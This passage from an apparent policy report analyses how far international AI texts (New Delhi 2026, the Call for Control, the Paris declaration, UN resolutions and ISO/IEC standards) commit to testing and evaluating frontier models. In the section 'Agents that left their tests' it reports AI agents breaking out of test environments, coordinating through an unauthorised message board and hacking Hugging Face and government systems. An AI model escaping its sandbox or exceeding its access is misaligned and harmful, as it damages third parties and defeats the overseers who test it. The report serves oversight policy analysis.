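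Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to building trust. They wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", "technical solutions" and suitable policy frameworks. The declaration does not contain the words "standard", "testing" or "evaluation".

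The New Delhi declaration comes closest to a promise on testing in its passage on the Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform for benchmarks, tools and other technical material that everyone would be able to use and adapt to local conditions. The signatories "recognize" its development but did not promise to contribute to it or use it, or say who would run it or when it would open.

Adapting benchmarks to each country also makes the results harder to compare, and comparison is a large part of an international benchmark's purpose. If India and Kenya each rewrote a set of medical questions to fit the diseases their clinics see, each would learn more about how a model performs locally, but their scores would no longer be comparable.

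The signatories use the word "voluntary" ten times in a short text. They "take note" of most of the initiatives it lists, a phrase that does not commit them to any action. In the only sentence with "we will", they promise to work towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty".

| Summit text | Who agreed | Testing and evaluation | Technical standards |
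|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | National policies to include "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" | Not mentioned |
| Seoul leaders' declaration and annex, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Support for national AI institutes, which may share or jointly create evaluations | An intention to promote international standards |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | "Audit", in a list of activities to support | "Policy standards" only |
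| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | "Benchmarks", on a voluntary platform | Not mentioned |

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, reports 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The Paris figure seems to include the word "safe", and two of the six references come from the sentence that praises the earlier summits. These counts are a crude measure, since governments can mention safety often without promising to test anything, but in these declarations both the references to safety and the promises on testing declined.

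### The companies' promise to test in more languages

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. The 13 companies behind them included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

The companies made two voluntary promises. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, which could help governments see the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second, titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", was to improve tests of AI in different languages and cultures, especially under-represented ones. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) reports that companies would work together on "flexible tools and benchmarks" for this purpose.

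*The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the New Delhi summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, reports that the usage data are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It gives no deadline for the testing promise. It also mentions no minimum number of languages, so a company could reasonably claim progress after adding a single benchmark in one more language.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Developers also often translate English tests, and the translations can leave out what matters locally. For instance, tuberculosis is far more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated set of medical questions may contain few of the questions that Indian patients would ask.

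In a hypothetical example, a model correctly answers 90% of general medical questions in Hindi but only 50% of questions about tuberculosis. If 1% of the questions in the translated test are about tuberculosis, the model scores 89.6%. If 10% of the questions from a clinic's patients are about tuberculosis, it answers 86% of their questions correctly. The clinic could not tell from either figure that the model gets half of the tuberculosis questions wrong. The evaluator has to know which questions to ask and report those results separately.

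Local experts can help with this. Bhatia and colleagues describe Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with community health workers in India. The workers knew how patients look for information, which words they use, and how long they like an answer to be.

Bhatia and colleagues call the promise an essential first step but worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, and they want detailed results published regularly, even for tests the companies run themselves. Some companies give researchers access to their models but choose which researchers get it.

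The Asia Group writes that the signatories are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima reporting system. This is a weak check because the OECD does not verify those reports and Meta has never filed one.

The promise also covers a different subject from the companies' Seoul commitments, which were about severe risks and when to hold a model back. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that the New Delhi commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New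 Delhi Declaration*, that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

Better multilingual tests could still be useful for safety, as the Network's joint exercises had shown. A company that takes the New Delhi promise seriously could check whether its models behave less safely in some languages than in others, but a company could also satisfy the promise by testing only whether its models are helpful.

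### What has appeared since February 2026

The most visible product so far is the Global AI Impact Commons, a public website that describes successful AI projects. Each entry lists the project's results, partners and the resources it needed in a standard format. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for courtrooms in India that African courts are now trying out.

This may help a ministry choosing software, but it is a catalogue of uses and does not test models. It also collects successes, so it does not show how often similar projects fail. Singh and colleagues suggest adding projects that failed or caused harm, and warn that the site will become unreliable without steady funding and upkeep.

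The Trusted AI Commons would matter more for evaluation, but it does not appear to have released its own benchmark or testing tool by early December 2026. It therefore remains at stage one of this report's scale, meaning that a text exists but no body is publicly responsible for the work.

The companies' promise on testing has produced little that outsiders can check. At the time of the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. This fits the promise, but the announcement doesn't show that any test has been published.

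India also has new testing projects that did not clearly result from either text. At the summit, organisers launched BODH, a platform that checks medical AI models against health data while protecting privacy. In August, the research group AI4Bharat at IIT Madras and the company Josh Talks launched Voice of India, which tests AI systems on Indian languages, accents and dialects, as well as safety and legal reasoning (Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026)). Voice of India is close to what the companies promised in February, but neither founder is known to have signed the commitments. It may have come more from long-standing Indian research on language technology than from the summit.

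The IndiaAI Safety Institute, a government body, could take on more of this work. Its mandate includes developing benchmarks and measurement systems, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. Yet in October the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) still called for India to set one up, which suggests that the existing institute has attracted little notice. India is also not a member of the Network.

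### Two explanations for the change

Supporters of the broader texts argue that most countries cannot test advanced AI and need other things first. Thirty-nine of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration had not signed in Paris. Of these, only Britain and the United States have an institute in the Network. For Fiji or Mozambique, a promise to develop evaluation metrics would mean little without engineers and computing power, but free access to other people's tools could be of some use.

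Officials from these countries have made similar arguments. At the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, an Indian minister said that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take a meaningful part in governing AI (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). At the launch of a Global South network for AI safety research, Abhishek Singh, who had co-chaired the Paris working group, said that people already agreed on the need for safe AI but that building the tools and benchmarks was difficult, since most tests are in English and India has 22 official languages. Kenya's envoy Philip Thigo called the network "timely but also late" because the Global South had been shut out of earlier safety discussions (Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*).

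The less flattering explanation is that the hosts gained signatures by leaving out whatever governments might disagree about. The United States endorsed the New Delhi text even though the White House official Michael Kratsios had said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". It could do so because the declaration imposed no obligations on it. Britain's change of mind is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons. It had refused to sign in Paris, citing a lack of clarity on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text is no clearer on either.

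The first explanation explains well what the hosts added, such as shared platforms and tests in more languages, but not why they dropped evaluation. India, Brazil and Nigeria had all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for evaluation metrics but let each country decide which were appropriate. A similar clause in the New Delhi text would have placed no burden on a country without a laboratory.

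The history of the Trusted AI Commons also points towards the second explanation. Singh and colleagues write that the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing, evaluating and deploying AI in the Global South. If this is the same project, as seems likely, the words "safety", "testing" and "evaluation" disappeared from its description before governments endorsed it. It is not publicly known who asked for the change. It may not have been the United States, whose institute still works with the Network on evaluation methods, and India had its own reasons to prefer a summit about development.

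More signatures also do little to make testing happen. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States, with a few in China, so other countries have little leverage over those companies. The United States and China, which have the most power to require tests, both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but neither promised any testing in it.

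A future summit could help countries without laboratories and still promote testing. One essay in the Carnegie India collection proposes that Switzerland, the host in 2027, start talks on a jointly funded scientific institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would independently audit AI models for countries that cannot afford to do so themselves. The institution would need money, staff and access to the models, so governments would have to promise considerably more than they did in New Delhi.

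## The 2026 Call for Control and Paris declaration

On 21 September 2026, seven months after the New Delhi summit, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked for mandatory tests before release, common standards and possibly a new international institution. On 9 November, a smaller group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris, promising a common way to evaluate frontier models. Both texts are much stronger on testing than anything governments agreed in Paris in 2025 or in New Delhi. But the signatories did not assign the work to any institution, and neither the United States nor China signed.

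### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the case in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) reports that agents also tried to hack other businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

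In the July case the harm occurred during testing, which governments usually think of as a way to find out whether a model is dangerous before the public can use it. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

People inside the companies also raised the alarm, including Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, who publicly warned about the speed of development in early September. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the country's news agency that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in (NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). He was already in contact with other leaders, and five days later he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call.

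### What the Call asks for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text of the Call, which is less than a page long. The leaders made three demands, each addressed to a different group.

The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Testing would be mandatory for the companies themselves only if a government required it by law, and the leaders did not promise to pass such a law. Without one, a company could still make the tests mandatory for its own staff.

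The signatories asked governments and regional organisations to further develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Because most of the signatories lead governments, this request comes closest to a promise. But "call for" is hard to distinguish from "urge", which the Toronto researchers do not count as a commitment.

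The most ambitious demand was for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification (checks that developers or states have done what they say) and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Before it could do the last of these, governments would have to agree on the thresholds, which they have not done since Seoul. The leaders also asked UN members only to "explore" the idea, so members could study it, reject it and still have done what was asked.

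All three demands are at stage one of this report's scale. The leaders set no deadline and named no institution to write the standards.

### Who signed the Call

The 20 countries on the list of 21 September were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed (President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026)).

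A day later, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. The Call remained open to leaders of other countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then.

Five of the Network's ten members were on the first list: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through the Commission, the EU. Britain was not, but in the same week its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

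### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month and used it to convene a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The meeting was a briefing and does not appear to have produced a resolution or joint statement, but it left a public record of what the companies wanted and where the main powers disagreed.

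The company heads asked for common tests more plainly than most of the governments did. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, and evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do (Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026)).

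The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for a common definition of an AI incident and for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would give governments the power to refuse permission, which was not in the Call.

The governments disagreed about whether rules for AI should be global. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. But Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to the Chinese news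 report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). China's ambassador called for solidarity and giving equal weight to development and security.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which no summit can do. But the United States and Russia can each veto them, and both had just objected to control from above the national level. A binding Council resolution on AI testing therefore looks unlikely for now.

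### Who signed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many of them by video, including Altman, Amodei and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The French government titled the resulting text a "call" (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)), and the Dutch government titled it a "declaration". This text is separate from the 2025 Paris summit statement.

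The list of signatories grew from six governments to nine within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

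The nine companies on the Dutch list were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada had listed a tenth, Sakana AI of Japan, and neither government explained the difference. According to the Canadian list, four research and policy groups also signed, including Bengio's LawZero. The declaration remained open to new endorsements.

The United States, China, Google and Meta were notably absent from the Dutch list. Amazon and xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments along with Google and Meta, were also missing, as were most supporters of the Call. Only five of the 20 countries on the Call's first list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) were also on the Dutch list, and neither Germany nor the European Commission was.

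Mistral's signature shows that one voluntary promise is a poor guide to the next. The company had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but in December 2025 METR still listed it among the companies without a suitable one.

Britain's signature is easier to understand. It said it had refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement because the text did not deal sufficiently with national security. The new declaration covers misuse of AI for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. Signing it makes Britain's 2025 explanation somewhat more believable, although Britain had also endorsed the New Delhi text, which covers none of these risks.

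### The clauses, and whom they bind

The declaration creates no legal duties for anyone. Politically, some of its clauses commit all the signatories, while others commit only governments ("policy makers") or only developers. The main clauses are these:

| Clause | Who is committed | Verb | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | No deadline and no body in charge |
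| Results in a standard format | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Public shared repository | All signatories | "creating" | The text only lists what it "could" contain |
| Compliance with safety standards, with independent evaluation | All signatories | "commit to ensure" | Only standards that a national authority has set or recognised |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | No promise to legislate |
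| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No set time or audience |
| Support for independent evaluators | Developers | "commit" to "support" | "Where appropriate", "as appropriate" and in line with existing practice |
| Ability to shut models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | Only operations "within their control" |
| Shared classification and reporting of incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" | A new mechanism is only something to explore |
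| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | Covers concerns about "systemic risks" |

The clause on the common framework matters most for standards. The framework "would be supported by common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies" that keep up with the models, which is the kind of work the Bletchley group had put off to "in due course". However, the signatories made a firm promise only to establish the framework, and the words "would be" make the standards part of its description. They also recognised the role that the Network "can play" in making methods and results comparable, but did not give it the job. Several of the Network's members, including the United States, had not signed.

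The promise to publish results in a standard format is easier to check, because its wording is firm ("we agree") and anyone can see whether the results appear. Its usefulness will depend on how much the format specifies. If the form had a single box for the score, one developer could enter the share of tasks its model solved at least once, and another the much lower share solved on every attempt. The form would need to record the metric, the number of attempts, the prompts and the margin of error, as the Network's guide already recommends.

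The exception for sensitive findings could be large. The signatories want the framework to focus on cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, and developers and governments have the most reason to keep results on the first two secret. A test that shows exactly where a model helps with a biological weapon would also help someone trying to build one. The public might get full results on less serious risks and very little on the risks that led to the meeting. Publishing the method and a rough grade, without the details, would be a reasonable compromise, but the declaration leaves that choice to whoever holds the findings.

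The clause on safety standards is the most strongly worded. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with these standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". But if a country's competent authority has not set or recognised any standards for frontier models, developers there have nothing to comply with.

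The clause also leaves unclear which authority is competent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, so if the clause means the authority where a developer is based, it depends for these three on the United States, which did not sign. If it means the authority where people use the model, each signatory government could set requirements for its own market. France, Finland and the Netherlands already have such an authority through the EU, whose powers a later section describes.

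One promise closely fits the July incident. Developers will put in place mechanisms to shut down models "including during training and internal use", and therefore before release as well. A company cannot shut down copies outside its control, which matters for developers such as Mistral that let anyone download some of their models. Developers acknowledged the danger that users can remove the safeguards from such models, but promised nothing specific about it.

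The Paris declaration leaves out two of the Call's main demands. It does not require tests before release or mention an international institution. It also never uses the word "threshold", although it cites the Seoul commitments, which were largely about thresholds. The word "verification" does not appear in the Canadian version. It appears once in the French and Dutch versions, in a list of shared priorities, without a commitment to verify anything.

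### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers promised to support "qualified independent evaluators", but they hedged this promise more heavily than any other. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration doesn't say who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the developer does. The Call had asked simply that evaluators get enough access to assess the risks.

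Two of the signatories had their own arrangements that autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

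OpenAI followed in mid-November, days after the Paris meeting. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* it announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Unlike the Paris declaration, both arrangements name the evaluators and address who controls publication. An evaluator inside a company can also see unreleased models, and the July incident showed that such models can cause harm.

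Since the clause calls only for support consistent with existing arrangements, Anthropic had probably met it before signing. A company that had never given an outside evaluator access could argue that it had no arrangement to be consistent with. The clause therefore confirms what the more open companies already do and puts little pressure on the others.

The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. A regulator sends examiners under a law, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them. Those terms matter because, after Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment, readers have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR does not sell the model, but it falls short of the public, comparable evidence the Paris signatories said they wanted.

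A government could turn these arrangements into the independent evaluation under national oversight that the declaration describes. It would have to decide who qualifies as an evaluator, what they may see, and on what grounds a company may redact a report. It could use the companies' agreements as a working model. Brakel (2026) reports in *We must pressure AI companies* that both chief executives had proposed on-site inspectors in September.

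### Too weak, or too small

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris declaration lacked teeth. The article also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. This is a serious gap. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives novices real help with a known biological weapon. The developer could disclose the danger, publish the non-sensitive results in the agreed format and still release the model without breaking any promise it made in Paris, unless a national authority had set a standard that forbade the release.

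Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute had made a similar complaint about the Call. He thought the proposals for inspectors and an international institution were excellent first steps, but he wanted independent oversight that binds companies. He also wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, until research had made it safe, and he warned governments against protecting companies from liability.

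The Paris clause on liability does not resolve Brakel's last concern. Governments recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, both to protect the people affected and to give companies "legal certainty". Either a law that made developers pay for the damage or one that capped what they pay would provide that certainty.

Josh Scott writes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how effective they can be without the United States and China. Companies in those two countries build nearly all frontier models. Testing takes time and money, so a developer that tests thoroughly may fall behind one that does not. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. Because Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, its signatories face this pressure from competitors at home as well as from China.

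The American refusal is a matter of principle, so better drafting would probably not have changed it. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would take no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI but would watch the technology closely (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The US government also has direct power over American developers. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, and it could presumably restrict what developers show to foreign evaluators.

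Supporters of the declaration can answer that three large American companies signed it even though the US government did not. The signatory governments also control access to their own markets and could require tests of any model sold there, wherever its developer is based. Britain's institute already tests frontier models with only voluntary access. A small group can also agree on more than a large one, as a comparison with the New Delhi Declaration shows.

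The absence of the United States and China is a good reason to doubt that the declaration will restrain the race between developers. But it hardly excuses leaving the technical promises undone, because agreeing on a reporting format, finding a host for the repository and opening channels for whistleblowers do not need American or Chinese consent. For the longer term, Brakel wants governments to invest now in hardware verification, meaning technology built into or around AI chips that could show how a country is using them, because a future deal between the United States and China would need it.

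### First steps

The Paris promises began at the first of this report's five stages. The signatories committed to a "structured framework for cooperation" but did not specify a secretariat, budget, next meeting or host for the repository.

Three days after the meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI, including AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both had signed the Paris declaration, so this may be a first step towards carrying it out. But the agreement also covers computing power and defence, and the two countries may well have been preparing it before November. OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators are also consistent with the declaration, but the negotiations probably began before the Paris meeting.

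The next large opportunity is Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when Miliband wants to put control of AI at the centre of the discussions. Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris, but both belong to the G20, and a single set of global standards would need both to agree.

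## The United Nations texts and the world standards bodies

The leaders who signed the Call in September 2026 wanted UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards for frontier AI. International standards bodies already exist, and in 2024 UN members asked them to work together on AI. ISO and IEC have published several dozen documents on AI through a joint committee, mostly on vocabulary, management, data and general quality. None of them provides a way to measure whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and the UN has not assigned anyone to write a standard that would.

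### Two texts from the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) was the UN's first general resolution on AI. Members adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to the Assembly's records. The United States proposed it, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The resolution is not binding and covers only non-military AI.

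The resolution lists 17 ways for countries to promote safe AI. Three of them concern standards or testing:

- measures for the "internationally interoperable identification, classification, evaluation, testing, prevention and mitigation" of risks, during development and before deployment;
- "internationally interoperable technical tools, standards or practices", with watermarks and other labels for AI-generated content as the main example;
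- "internationally interoperable frameworks, practices and standards for training and testing" AI systems, mainly to protect people from discrimination, bias and misuse.

Faveri and colleagues call rules interoperable if they deliberately overlap and are consistent with each other. For example, Brazil and Japan could keep different AI laws and still accept the same test report.

With the first item, all 193 UN members endorsed the idea of testing before deployment, which only ten countries and the EU had endorsed at Bletchley. But the wording is very weak. The Assembly "encourages" states to promote safe AI by "encouraging effective measures", and only "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. It did not choose a test or a body to write one.

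In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology, which called on standards bodies to collaborate on "interoperable artificial intelligence standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". These bodies could do the work, but only one of the three main ones, ITU, is a UN agency, and the members offered no money and set no deadline. The Compact's part on AI also has no clause like the resolution's on testing before deployment.

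The members kept the firmer promises they made in the Compact, which were to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly established both in 2025, and both were operating by July 2026.

### What the panel and the Geneva dialogue added

The panel has 40 members from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity. It published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel found "no comparable evaluation standards" across jurisdictions, and found that leading developers were applying their own risk thresholds "without standardized evaluation or external verification". It described the existing forums, including the joint ISO and IEC committee and the network of national institutes, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

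The panel discussed the weaknesses of fixed tests, such as memorised answers and questions that have become too easy, and what could replace them. It sees more promise in tests where a model carries out tasks in a changing environment, but these cost more to build, and few organisations have paid for them. It also concluded that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users. A standard that covered only the model would therefore miss much of the risk from agents.

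These findings give the UN a better account of the problem than it had in 2024, but the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations to governments (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The most specific proposal on testing came from Costa Rica, whose representative co-chaired the session on safe AI. She said the world "does not need more AI principles" and called for a common way to prove that people are carrying out the existing ones. An automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, records her plan for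 "minimal viable interoperability". Before the next dialogue, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in many languages. Later they might recognise each other's tests and certificates.

A speaker from the Indian technology company Infosys said that even the first step, matching the requirements of different rules and standards, can be difficult. His company had tried to do this with AI. Both the EU's AI Act and an ISO standard call for transparency, but he said that ISO meant being able to explain the model, while the EU meant keeping logs and other evidence, so a company could satisfy one and fail the other. He concluded that someone has to compare the rules control by control, because matching the headings is not enough.

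None of this became an agreed outcome. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs found: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and international cooperation. The last includes "interoperable approaches", but none of the four is about technical standards or testing. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a session after that.

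### How a draft becomes an international standard

The standards bodies work quite differently from a UN meeting. In ISO and IEC, national members take a draft through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** A national member usually suggests the project. The committee's participating members vote on it over about 12 weeks. At least two-thirds of those voting must agree, and in a large committee at least five must offer experts.
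2. **Working group.** The experts write and revise a working draft. National bodies nominate them, but they take part as individuals.
3. **Committee draft.** The national members in the committee send comments, and the experts have to deal with each one. They may need more than one round.
4. **Enquiry.** All national members can vote on the draft, again over about 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all the votes may be negative.
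5. **Approval and publication.** If the experts make technical changes after the enquiry, the members vote once more, over eight weeks. ISO and IEC then publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

The process usually takes about three years. The quarter rule lets a minority of 16 stop a draft if 60 members vote. It also means that a published standard has broad support, which is much of its value to a company that sells in many countries.

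ITU's members are governments, but companies and universities can pay to join its technical work. Its study groups write standards, which ITU calls "Recommendations". ITU can often approve a technical text within a few months of a study group agreeing on it. Study Group 21 works on AI benchmarking, and that work was the basis for a workshop in Geneva in July 2026.

ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, some still in draft, from ISO, IEC, ITU and two other bodies. Faveri and Marchant, using a broader definition, had collected more than 1,400. Faveri and colleagues warn that firms no longer know which standards to follow.

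### What the joint committee has published

ISO and IEC set up SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI, in 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. The table shows some of SC 42's main publications. "TS" marks a technical specification, a less formal type of document discussed below.

| Document | Subject | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Concepts and terminology | Whether two parties mean the same thing by a word |
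| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risk | How an organisation finds and treats risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Management system for AI | Policies, responsibilities, records and reviews |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Impact assessment | How an organisation considers effects on people |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Rules for certifiers | Whether an auditor is competent to certify under 42001 |
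| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | Performance of classification models | How accurately a model sorts items into categories |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Robustness of neural networks | Whether small changes to the input alter the output |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) | Overview of testing AI systems | How to apply general software testing to AI |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known international standard on AI. An organisation that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any out. An outside auditor can then certify the management system. A hospital buying software, for example, can learn from the certificate that the supplier has a procedure for complaints and someone responsible for following it.

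Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which Anthropic announced it had received in January 2025, provides little information about a model's dangerous abilities. The standard would not have required Anthropic's auditor to work out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the question that METR and Anthropic struggled with in 2026. It also does not set a level of ability at which a company must stop.

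The documents on measurement come closer, but SC 42 wrote most of them for simpler systems. TS 4213, for instance, suits a filter that sorts messages into dangerous and harmless. Suppose a filter flags 50 messages, of which 40 are dangerous, and misses 20 other dangerous ones. Its precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its recall is 40/60, or 67%. A developer could use such figures to report how well its filter blocks requests for help with weapons, but they would not show what the model could do for someone who got past the filter.

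SC 42's programme includes further parts of the 42119 series, on red-teaming and on the quality of systems that answer written prompts. A red-teaming standard would be the most relevant to advanced AI so far, and could make different teams' work easier to compare. The other project covers quality, which is a broader idea than danger.

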